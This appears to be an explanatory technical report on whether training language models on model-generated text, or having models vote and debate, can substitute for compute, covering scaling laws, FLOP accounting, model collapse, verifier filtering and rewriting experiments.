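# Synthetic-data retraining and model-to-model interaction as substitutes for compute

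## How the two methods work and how their cost is counted

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Developers set the parameters in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and after every batch of predictions an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of instructions, worked answers and graded attempts to train the model to answer questions or write programs. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

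More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, but it is expensive, so developers look for ways to reach a given capability with less of it. One way is to train a model on synthetic data, which is text that another model (or an earlier copy of the same one) wrote and that a filter kept. Another is to leave training unchanged and have models sample, vote, debate or pass work to one another when a question arrives. Whether either method replaces compute is hard to tell without careful accounting, because generating the training text and running the debate also use compute, so the method may only move compute from one stage to another.

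### The basic scaling law

The usual measure of progress in pretraining is loss, a model's error in predicting text that it did not see in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula that work on synthetic data still builds on:

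L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Both penalties shrink slowly as N and D grow. With an exponent of about 0.35, doubling the parameters removes only about a fifth of the size penalty.

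Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula's original constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these constants, the formula gives a model with 3 billion parameters and 60 billion training tokens a loss of about 1.82 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 2.30.

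The two penalties are almost equal because the example uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best ratio on the corrected fit. The best ratio barely changes with the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it scales as compute to the power (a − b)/(a + b), and the exponents a and b are nearly equal. A developer with more compute should therefore increase the model size and the amount of training text by about the same factor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 to 1 is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

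The formula is less reliable outside the range of runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on larger runs, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than a fit to ordinary ratios would predict. This matters for any claimed saving at large scale, because the baseline is often a fitted curve rather than a trained model.

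### Six FLOP to train, two to read or write

Compute can be calculated from N and D. A model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so reading or writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, it needs gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights. Together, the two passes take 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, or 6ND for a whole run. Training the example model therefore takes 6 × 3 billion × 60 billion, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

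The rule ignores attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically less than 10% of total compute for the models it covered. But the compute attention needs per token rises with the length of the context. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) dropped the simple rule partly for that reason, because it studied small models with long contexts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) adjusts the rule for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. It counts only the parameters active for each token and adds a correction for the routing.

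FLOP are also an imperfect measure of monetary cost. According to Sardana and colleagues, a chip typically runs at 40–60% of its theoretical speed in training but can fall to about 1% when generating text, because it produces tokens one at a time and is limited by the speed of its memory. In one of their comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens needed only 1.3% more FLOP than the compute-optimal model of equal quality, but cost 36% more than the cheapest one. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, point out that large batches and short contexts often remove this bottleneck, and that someone producing training text in bulk can arrange for both. FLOP therefore probably reflect the cost of bulk rewriting fairly well but understate the cost of a chain of models that respond in turn while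 a user waits.

### Retraining on text that models wrote

Retraining has four steps: prompting a generator, generating data, filtering it, and training on a mixture that includes the data that passed the filter. Self-Instruct, a method from December 2022, is a clear early example from post-training, and *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* describes it in detail.

1. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand with their colleagues. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight example instructions and asked for more. After the first round, two of the eight came from the model's own earlier output, for variety.
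2. GPT-3 wrote new instructions, and then inputs and answers to go with them.
3. A filter threw out instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones or that asked for things a text model cannot do, such as drawing a picture. About 52,000 instructions and 82,000 input-and-answer pairs remained.
4. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on the result. It then outperformed the original by 33% on a benchmark of 119 tasks.

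The filter was light. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the surviving examples by hand, only 54% were valid in every field. The training still helped, which the researchers attributed to even the faulty examples mostly having the right format or being partly correct.

In pretraining, the generator usually restates existing documents, a practice known as rewriting. Roberts and colleagues used a small model to turn web pages into mathematical expositions, lists of questions and answers, tables or tutorials, and mixed these with natural text in fixed proportions. The generator may be stronger than the model in training, which makes the procedure a form of distillation, or it may be the same model or one of equal strength. This difference affects how compute is counted, because a stronger generator carries over the results of someone's earlier, larger training run. A stronger generator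 can also improve the result. When Self-Instruct took the answers from a stronger model and kept everything else the same, the trained model improved by a further 10%. Distillation can also use the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, so that the student learns which wrong answers were nearly right.

### Several model calls on one question

Interaction does not change the models' parameters. Its simplest form is sample voting, in which a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used. In a debate, several instances answer, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In a mixture of agents, several models answer and one further call composes a single reply from all their answers. In a cascade, a model that uses little compute answers first, a test checks the answer, and the question goes to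 a model that uses more compute only if the answer fails. A cascade therefore saves compute only if most questions stop at the first model and the test uses little compute.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) calculates the compute used for sampling by counting the prompt once and multiplying the tokens in an answer by the number of answers. If the 3-billion-parameter model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes an answer of 500, it uses 9 × 10^12 FLOP. Ten answers to the same prompt take 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP, only four times as much, because the model reads the prompt once. Debate doesn't save compute this way, because every participant must also read what the others wrote in each round.

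### Paying once and paying per task

Training a model uses compute once, while inference, the running of the finished model, uses compute every time. Sardana and colleagues add the two together, counting 6N FLOP for each training token and 2N for each token in use, where N is the number of parameters. By this count, a smaller model trained on more text can use less compute overall. In their example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same quality takes more compute at the start but saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or 17%.

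Synthetic data mostly adds one-off compute, while interaction adds compute to every task. A voting scheme can therefore seem to add almost no compute on a test of a few hundred questions. In the example above, ten votes use 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP more per question than a single answer. After 40 million questions, the extra compute equals that of the model's training run. If an ordinary exchange takes 1,500 tokens, a service that handles a few billion tokens a day would answer that many questions within weeks.

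A full account of either method has five items to charge.

- **The generator's own training.** Busbridge and colleagues put this into their cost formula with two switches, one for the teacher's training and one for running it, which gives four cases, from a teacher that costs nothing to a teacher whose whole cost falls on one student. The choice can decide the verdict. On their fitted law, distillation can beat ordinary training when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and it never does when a single student must pay for the teacher's training. Charging a share seems reasonable when many students use the same teacher.
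- **Generation.** The generator reads a prompt or source document and writes new text, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Roberts and colleagues include this in their budget and note that three earlier scaling laws for synthetic data do not, so those laws answer the question of how much to rewrite when rewriting is free.
- **Discarded output.** If a filter keeps half of what the generator writes, each kept token costs twice as much to produce. A perfect filter on the Self-Instruct data would have kept 54%, which means nearly 1.9 examples written for each one used.
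- **Checking.** Running a short program to test an answer costs very little. A verifier that is itself a model as large as the generator costs about as much to read a candidate as the generator spent on writing it.
- **Inference per task.** This covers every vote, every round of debate and every reading of someone else's answer, multiplied by the number of tasks over the model's life.

Published accounts are rarely complete. Roberts and colleagues, who are more careful than most, acknowledge leaving out the rewriter's pretraining. These formulas also omit the compute used to find a recipe that works, which may be large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reporting that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users.

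### Three meanings of "substitute"

The compute multiplier is how many times less compute a method needs than a stated baseline to reach the same result. If ordinary training needs 5 × 10^21 FLOP to reach some loss and a method needs 10^21, counting all the compute it uses, the multiplier is 5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks such gains across the industry. A multiplier measured at one scale is a poor guide to its value at the next, and "substitute for compute" can mean three different things depending on how the multiplier changes as scale grows.

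If the multiplier grows with the compute budget, the method is a substitute for compute in the strongest sense, because a developer who has it gains a larger lead over one who has only hardware as budgets increase. If the multiplier stays constant, the method reduces the compute needed for every result by the same factor, and further progress depends on compute just as it did before. If the multiplier shrinks, the method helps small developers catch up with results that larger ones already have, but it helps the largest training runs less and less.

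The gap between two loss curves does not by itself show whether a method's compute saving changes with scale. Suppose a method lowers loss by 0.05 at every scale. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, that reduction corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.8 for the 3-billion-parameter example. With a hundred times the compute, it corresponds to about 4.5, because the baseline has less penalty left to remove and each further reduction takes more compute. Conversely, a constant multiplier of 5 produces a gap of 0.12 at the smaller scale and only 0.05 at the larger. A narrowing gap is therefore compatible with a constant saving.

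A constant saving in compute can be compared with the yearly growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* covers 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, a constant fivefold saving equals about one year of growth, and a developer gets it only once. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that the training compute of leading models later grew more slowly than one might have expected, as laboratories put their limited compute into post-training. While growth is slower, the same fivefold saving equals more than a year of growth.

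## What theory says model-generated data and discussion can add

Information theory sets a limit on both methods. One of its basic results, the data processing inequality, is that processing something cannot add information about the world that the thing did not already contain. A model that learned about the world from a set of documents can reword, combine or lose what was in them, but its output depends on the world only through those documents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, write the inequality as

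I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer to a question, C is everything available to a model, and M is any message written on the basis of C. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose every map in a training set omits a certain village. The model can write a million descriptions of the region, and a few may put a village in the right spot by luck, but no reader could tell which ones.

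For synthetic data or a discussion to add information, some of it has to come in from outside. It can come from:

- source documents, since a generator that rewrites a page passes on some of its content, which is new to a student that has not trained on that page
- verifiers, because each accept-or-reject verdict carries up to one bit about whether an answer is right
- tools, such as a search engine or a measuring instrument
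- people who write, correct or choose among outputs
- models with different evidence, including a stronger teacher.

The inequality applies to an ideal reader with unlimited time to think, and real models fall far short of that. The product of two large primes contains complete information about both, yet finding them can take years of calculation. Similarly, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a model of limited ability can get better answers from the same prompt by taking more samples or reasoning for longer. A proof checker helps for the same reason. The axioms determine whether a proof is valid, so the verdict gives an ideal reader no new information, but it spares a real model a calculation it could not have done reliably. Training on the checked proofs then stores the results in the parameters, so the model need not repeat the work for every question. The inequality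 therefore rules out very little in mathematics and programming, and what matters there is whether generation and checking take less compute than the training they replace.

### What a filter adds

Suppose a generator answers questions correctly 20% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 180 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones, so about 69% of the 260 kept answers are right. Each kept answer requires about 3.8 generations and as many checks, and each kept answer that is right requires about 5.6 of each.

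The whole improvement from 20% to 69% comes from the verdicts. Before the check, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right is 0.72 bits, and the verdict removes half of that on average. A second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share of right answers to about 95% if its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's. Running the same verifier again would not help if it repeated its mistakes.

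The result also depends heavily on the generator's accuracy. On harder questions, where the generator is right only 2% of the time, about 16% of the answers the same verifier keeps are right, and it takes about 56 generations to get each right answer kept. So a fixed verifier helps least on questions at the edge of the generator's ability, where a developer would most like to get new training data.

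### Model collapse and the replies to it

Retraining on unfiltered model output can make models worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, first lose the rare content of the original data and eventually most of its variety. The main cause is that every sample is finite, though imperfect training procedures and models too limited in form to represent the data also add error. A phrase with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If it is missing, a model that faithfully reproduces that sample will never write it. The paper also proves that, for data drawn from a bell curve, the variance shrinks to zero if each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed-size sample of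 the previous generation's output.

They also tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on real text, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. Performance got worse, and later generations produced some passages that the first model never would have. The decline was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

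Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers have no reason to discard old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it, using linear regression because its errors can be calculated exactly. If new data replace old, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. In language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, loss likewise rose when synthetic stories replaced the originals, and stayed level or fell when the researchers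 kept everything.

This reply removes much of the worry about collapse, but it doesn't show that synthetic data saves compute. In the regression, no later model beats the first. Each generation also trains on a larger set than the last, so ten generations take 55 times as much training as the first model alone, for a slightly worse result. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) limited the compute by training every generation on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. Error rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They also found that a little synthetic data could reduce error when real data were scarce, while any amount increased it when real data were ample.

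The counter-reply came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They proved, again for regression, that a mixture of real and synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping, even if only one example in 1,000 is synthetic. The test error on such a mixture has the two usual parts, bias and variance, and a third part that comes from the mismatch between synthetic and real data. As the training set grows, bias and variance shrink towards zero, but the third part approaches

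p² × (size of the mismatch)

where p is the synthetic share of the data. More data in the same proportions does nothing to reduce it.

A synthetic share of one in 1,000 is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula puts the floor under the error at a millionth of the mismatch, compared with a hundredth for a share of 10%. If the noise in the data and the mismatch both have size 1, the ordinary error falls to the level of the floor at about 100 examples per parameter when 10% of the data is synthetic, but only at about a million when 0.1% is. The definition of synthetic data is also broad enough to cover any data that differ in distribution from the test data, so ordinary web text would leave the same kind of floor if the test concerned something else.

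The two groups mostly studied different questions, so both results can be true of the same system. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over generations. In their model, the errors in synthetic data are fresh random noise, which later data dilute. Dohmatob and colleagues studied whether more data keeps helping when all the synthetic examples err in the same direction, in which case the errors don't average out.

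For compute, the floor matters more. It hardly affects a small training run, but a run large enough to push the ordinary error down to the floor gains almost nothing from further data. This is a theoretical reason to expect any compute saving from flawed, unfiltered synthetic data to shrink with scale. Larger models may not help either. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, they generally suffer more from the mismatch, though this can reverse once they have more parameters than training examples. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* derives an exception to the whole pattern, in which generations of learners settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading, though only for networks much simpler than a language model.

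### Where an imperfect verifier stops progress

How good does a filter have to be? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked this out for a simple classifier that learns to assign one of two labels from unlimited filtered data. The answer depends on a breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Here φ is the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of incorrect labels that it accepts. The verifier in the filtering example has φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.1, so p* = 0.9. The student classifies perfectly if the generator's error rate is below 90% and gets everything wrong if it is above. This is equivalent to requiring that correct labels outnumber incorrect ones in the kept set, and a set that is 69% correct easily meets this condition.

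A threshold this sharp depends on unlimited data and on errors that average out. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this analysis treats synthetic data as true labels with random noise added, whereas a real generator's mistakes come from incorrect patterns it has learned. A student model can learn those patterns as easily as correct ones.

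Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices. A student trained on ten million unfiltered synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, performed worse than the generator. Filtering the examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The students overtook the generator when p* reached about 0.65, which the researchers call close to the generator's error rate. The match is loose because a generator that answers about 20% of cases correctly has an error rate closer to 0.8.

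In a second test, on news summaries written by Llama-2, the stronger Llama-3 was a worse verifier than Llama-2 itself. Selecting summaries with Llama-3 was about as good as selecting at random, while a student trained on Llama-2's selection outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, and that the news articles supplied new information, since the generator had not trained on most of them. If so, the model did not really improve itself from its own output.

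Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a model and a verifier repeat the cycle many times. In their regression setting, the verifier accepts any example close enough to its own estimate of the truth. This filtering removes noisy examples, which makes the model's estimate steadier, but it also pulls that estimate towards the verifier's, which may be wrong. They proved that over many rounds the model's estimate converges on the centre of the verifier's knowledge, wherever the truth lies, as long as the amount of verified data keeps growing.

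In a made-up example, the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round of retraining halves the model's distance from that centre. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, then 10.25, then about 10.6, and gradually approaches 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1, so retraining helps, but stopping after two rounds would be better. A model that starts at 10.3 gets worse in every round. The same verifier therefore improves a weak model and harms a good one. A stricter verifier moves the model towards the same end point faster. The estimate converges on the truth only if the verifier has no bias, and even then a single round is never enough, however much data it uses.

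Filtered retraining with a biased verifier saves compute until the model is about as accurate as the verifier. After that, more rounds waste compute or make the model worse. A proof checker or a complete test suite may not impose this limit. For open-ended writing, where the verifier is usually a person or another model, the limit seems hard to avoid.

Yi and colleagues found the predicted early gains and later plateau in two experiments, though neither is a clean test of the theory. In the first, an image generator started from only 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output. It scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so the method mostly transferred information from one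 network to another, and it had to generate ten images for each one it kept. In the second experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and the verifier kept those closest to summaries written by people. Quality still levelled off within 15 rounds. The verifier's bias probably doesn't fully explain this, since it had the human summaries to compare against. Another reason may be that such a small model can write only a limited range of summaries.

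The amount of data per round matters too. In Yi and colleagues' formula, part of the remaining error is sampling noise, which disappears only if later rounds use more verified data than earlier ones. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a related pattern in experiments with filtered data. Performance first improved and then declined when every round generated the same amount of data, but it rose more smoothly, and generally kept rising, when the amount grew. Generating more data each round takes much more compute, however. Under one schedule in the paper, the amount doubles each round, so the tenth round generates 512 times as much data as the first.

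### Why votes need independent errors

Voting adds computation but no outside information when all the votes come from one model and one prompt. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time. If its answers are independent, the majority of five is right about 68% of the time. Eleven votes reach about 75%, and 101 votes about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, five votes reduce its accuracy to 32%. With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it is the most common, even without a majority.

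In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models this with a correlation ρ, the probability that the voters are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise, they err independently. If ρ is 0.5 and each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 64% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 80%.

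A single correlation may be too simple a description, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 60%, and the correlation between two of its answers is 0.375. Under Liu and colleagues' single-correlation model, five votes with that correlation would give about 65% accuracy. The actual result is 58%, worse than a single answer, because voting raises accuracy on the easy questions to about 99% but lowers it on the hard ones to about 16%. How much voting helps therefore depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions, which average accuracy does not measure.

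### What discussion adds

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the data processing inequality to prove that a discussion adds no information about the correct answer if every participant sees the same evidence (Proposition 3.1 of *PACE*). The transcript depends only on shared evidence, private evidence and chance, so if the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, the transcript adds nothing either. Tran and Kiela reach a similar conclusion with a simulation argument. A single model that sees everything could in principle write every message the other participants would have sent and then decide as they would, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher than theirs.

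These proofs also concern ideal readers, and discussion might still help in two cases. The first is when evidence is split among the participants. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the example of three random bits, each known to one participant, and the question of whether the number of ones is odd. One or two of the bits leave the answer at 50–50, while all three settle it, so the participants must share what they know. The second is when models use long contexts badly. Tran and Kiela show that once a single model effectively loses enough of its context, several models that each handle a part may recover more, although they still can't recover more than the full context contains. Discussion isn't guaranteed to help in either case, because the participants must also pass on the right facts and interpret them correctly.

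Discussion can also lead participants from right answers to wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a round of discussion with two fixed rates, the share of wrong participants who become right and the share of right participants who become wrong. If the first is 30% and the second is 10%, average accuracy moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, and a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. As models improve, the same discussion would go from raising accuracy to lowering it unless the rates improved too. Fixed rates are a crude assumption, since a participant probably yields more easily to four opponents than to one, and the result describes participants' average accuracy, not the accuracy of a final vote.

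The cost needs counting here too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

K is the number of participants, T the number of rounds, and r the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 500, r is one third, so five participants debating for two rounds use as many tokens as about 17 samples. If errors were independent, a majority vote over 17 samples, each correct 60% of the time, would be correct 80% of the time, and a debate would have to exceed that to justify the tokens it uses. The formula counts the full prompt for every sample, so reading the prompt once for all of them would allow even more votes.

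### Many agents or one larger budget

Liu and colleagues ask when dividing a fixed budget among many agents works better than giving it all to one. They define an agent's edge as how much better than chance its answers are, and assume that the edge grows as the budget to the power β. They consider a hierarchy in which small groups of agents vote and each group's result counts as one vote in a group at the next level. A hierarchy is necessary because no model can read an unlimited number of messages.

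Each layer of voting enlarges the edge over chance, while correlated errors and information lost in messages reduce it. In groups of three with independent errors, a majority vote multiplies a small edge by about 1.5, so a weak signal grows from layer to layer only if messages preserve more than two thirds of the edge at each step. Below that threshold, the signal fades to chance, and adding agents makes the result worse. This abrupt change is the phase transition in the paper's title. When errors are correlated with ρ at 0.3, the gain per layer falls from 1.5 to 1.35 even with perfect messages, which leaves less room for loss.

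When the signal grows, N agents multiply the edge by N to some power s. Each agent, however, has only B/N of the total budget B, so the combined edge is proportional to

N^s × (B/N)^β = B^β × N^(s − β)

Dividing the budget is better than giving it all to one agent if s is greater than β. For groups of three with independent errors and perfect messages, s is about 0.37, so the hierarchy does better only if doubling a single agent's budget would increase its edge by less than about 29%. Larger groups raise s, but it stays below 0.5 under majority voting with independent errors.

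If the condition holds, the advantage grows with the number of agents, which would make interaction a substitute for compute in the strongest sense, but it grows only while the edge is small. Accuracy levels off once most answers are right or shared errors dominate, so the model predicts the largest gains for weak agents that improve slowly with more budget. Liu and colleagues tested these boundaries in simulations built on the same assumptions, so their results check the mathematics but don't show whether language models behave this way.

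None of these theories gives a compute multiplier for a real model. Their formulas depend on quantities that must be measured experimentally, such as how often a verifier accepts wrong answers to hard questions, how errors cluster, or how fast one agent improves with a larger budget. Small differences in these quantities can reverse the result, as the two voting calculations with equal accuracy and equal correlation show. The regression results also assume that there is one true set of parameters, and Yi and colleagues concede that there may not be one for natural language. These theories can show that a saving is possible or that it must eventually stop, but not whether the saving for a model with billions of parameters would stop at 10% of its compute or 90%.

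## Experiments on rewritten training text when natural text is plentiful

A developer with plenty of natural text can train on new pages instead of having a model rewrite old ones. Rewriting therefore saves compute only if it reduces training compute by more than the compute used to produce the rewritten tokens. Reported savings range from almost nothing to more than tenfold, and much of the difference seems to come from which natural text researchers used as the baseline.

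### Two reported speed-ups

DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, makes one of the largest claims. The company, which sells data curation, introduces BeyondWeb, its method for turning web pages into question-and-answer pairs, teaching material and other formats. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the benchmark accuracy of the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. That is a 7.7-fold speed-up. Matching the 180-billion-token result for Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's earlier set of rewritten text, took 66.2 billion tokens, a 2.7-fold speed-up.

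Neither figure isolates the effect of rewriting. BeyondWeb's source pages were a high-quality selection from DCLM, a web corpus filtered more carefully than RedPajama, so the 7.7 figure reflects both better source pages and rewriting. The 2.7 figure compares two sets of rewritten text, so it doesn't measure how much compute either saves over natural text. A cleaner test would train one model on the selected DCLM pages unaltered and another on the rewritten versions. BeyondWeb's accuracy lead over RedPajama changed little with model size, from 7.3 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to 7.1 at 8 billion.

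In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B, an open model, to rewrite web pages as encyclopaedia-style articles or as questions and answers. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text. They also had Mistral-7B write textbook chapters from outlines. Training on these chapters alone gave notably higher loss, and a mixture containing one third chapters overtook web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

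Kang and colleagues used an even weaker baseline than DatologyAI, because their web text was unfiltered. They liken rewriting for quality to aggressive filtering, and an ordinary filter might have achieved part of the speed-up with much less compute. Their evidence on scale is mixed. Mixtures with rewritten text kept their advantage when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on more data, but when they fixed the data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to larger models, synthetic data looked less favourable and rewritten text alone fell behind web text.

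Both speed-ups count only the tokens used in training. Neither includes the compute that the generator used.

### Charging for the rewriting

Roberts and colleagues include that compute with a simple formula:

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r RD

As before, N and D are the numbers of model parameters and training tokens. N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R, the rewrite fraction, is the share of training tokens that are rewritten. The factor of 4 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter to read each source token and 2 to write each new one.

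For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter with a rewrite fraction of 0.32 adds 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 12% of the training compute. If the rewriter is as large as the model and all the text is rewritten, rewriting adds 67%, so it must speed up training by a factor of more than 1.67 to save any compute. If a filter keeps only half of the rewrites, the added compute rises to 24% in the first case and 133% in the second.

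Under the same formula, counting the compute used for generation reduces the speed-ups above most when a large rewriter supplies text for a small model. A 7-billion-parameter generator that supplies a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model uses more compute than the training itself, which lowers Kang and colleagues' speed-up from 5–10 times to about 2–4 times. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the range is about 3–7 times. If a 3-billion-parameter rewriter supplied 40% of the tokens for DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model, generation would add 10% to the training compute and lower the speed-up from 7.7 times to about 7.

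The formula assumes that a rewrite is as long as its source. If the source is four times as long, as it may be when the rewriter condenses a page into a table, the 4 in the formula becomes 10. Even in bulk, rewriting may well also take several times as much chip time as its FLOP count suggests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter produced about 9,200 tokens per second on each H100 chip, which by the formula is about 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Kang and colleagues give a training speed that works out to about twice that rate on the A100, an older and slower chip.

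### Larger rewriters stop helping

The compute needed for rewriting depends heavily on how large the rewriter has to be. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a rewriter with 70 billion parameters would add about 500% to the training compute, compared with 12% for one with 1.7 billion. Three groups compared rewriters of different sizes, and all found a size beyond which a larger rewriter hardly helped, but that size differed between groups.

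Niklaus and colleagues found no clear benefit from using a rewriter larger than about 1 billion parameters. They used five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, to rewrite web pages as mathematical word problems, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each rewriter's output. The average benchmark score rose from 13.8 with the smallest rewriter to 15.3 with the 1-billion-parameter one, and was 14.8 with the largest. The pattern was similar for trained models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. For the largest trained model, the 12-billion-parameter rewriter beat the 1-billion-parameter one by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

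DatologyAI found only marginal gains from rewriters larger than 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters consistently beat the 3-billion-parameter version, but that the 70-billion-parameter version was no better for questions and answers and worse for articles. Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. Niklaus and colleagues also tried a complicated prompt that asked the rewriter to plan before writing, and the 4-billion-parameter model did better with it than the 1-billion-parameter one.

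One possible reason a stronger model does not write better training text is that the source page supplies most of the content, so the rewriter doesn't need to know much. Another is that the stronger model's output may be less varied. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 word problems from each of two similarly sized models. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of cases, yet SmolLM2's output made better training data. Of Qwen 3's outputs, 115 began with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Across more model families, rigid formatting was associated with lower scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting during post-training, which may account for some of its advantage.

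If a rewriter of 1 to 8 billion parameters is good enough for training a model of any size, rewriting takes a smaller share of the compute budget as models grow. None of these studies tested whether a much larger model would need a better rewriter.

### Formats, costs and what the benchmarks measure

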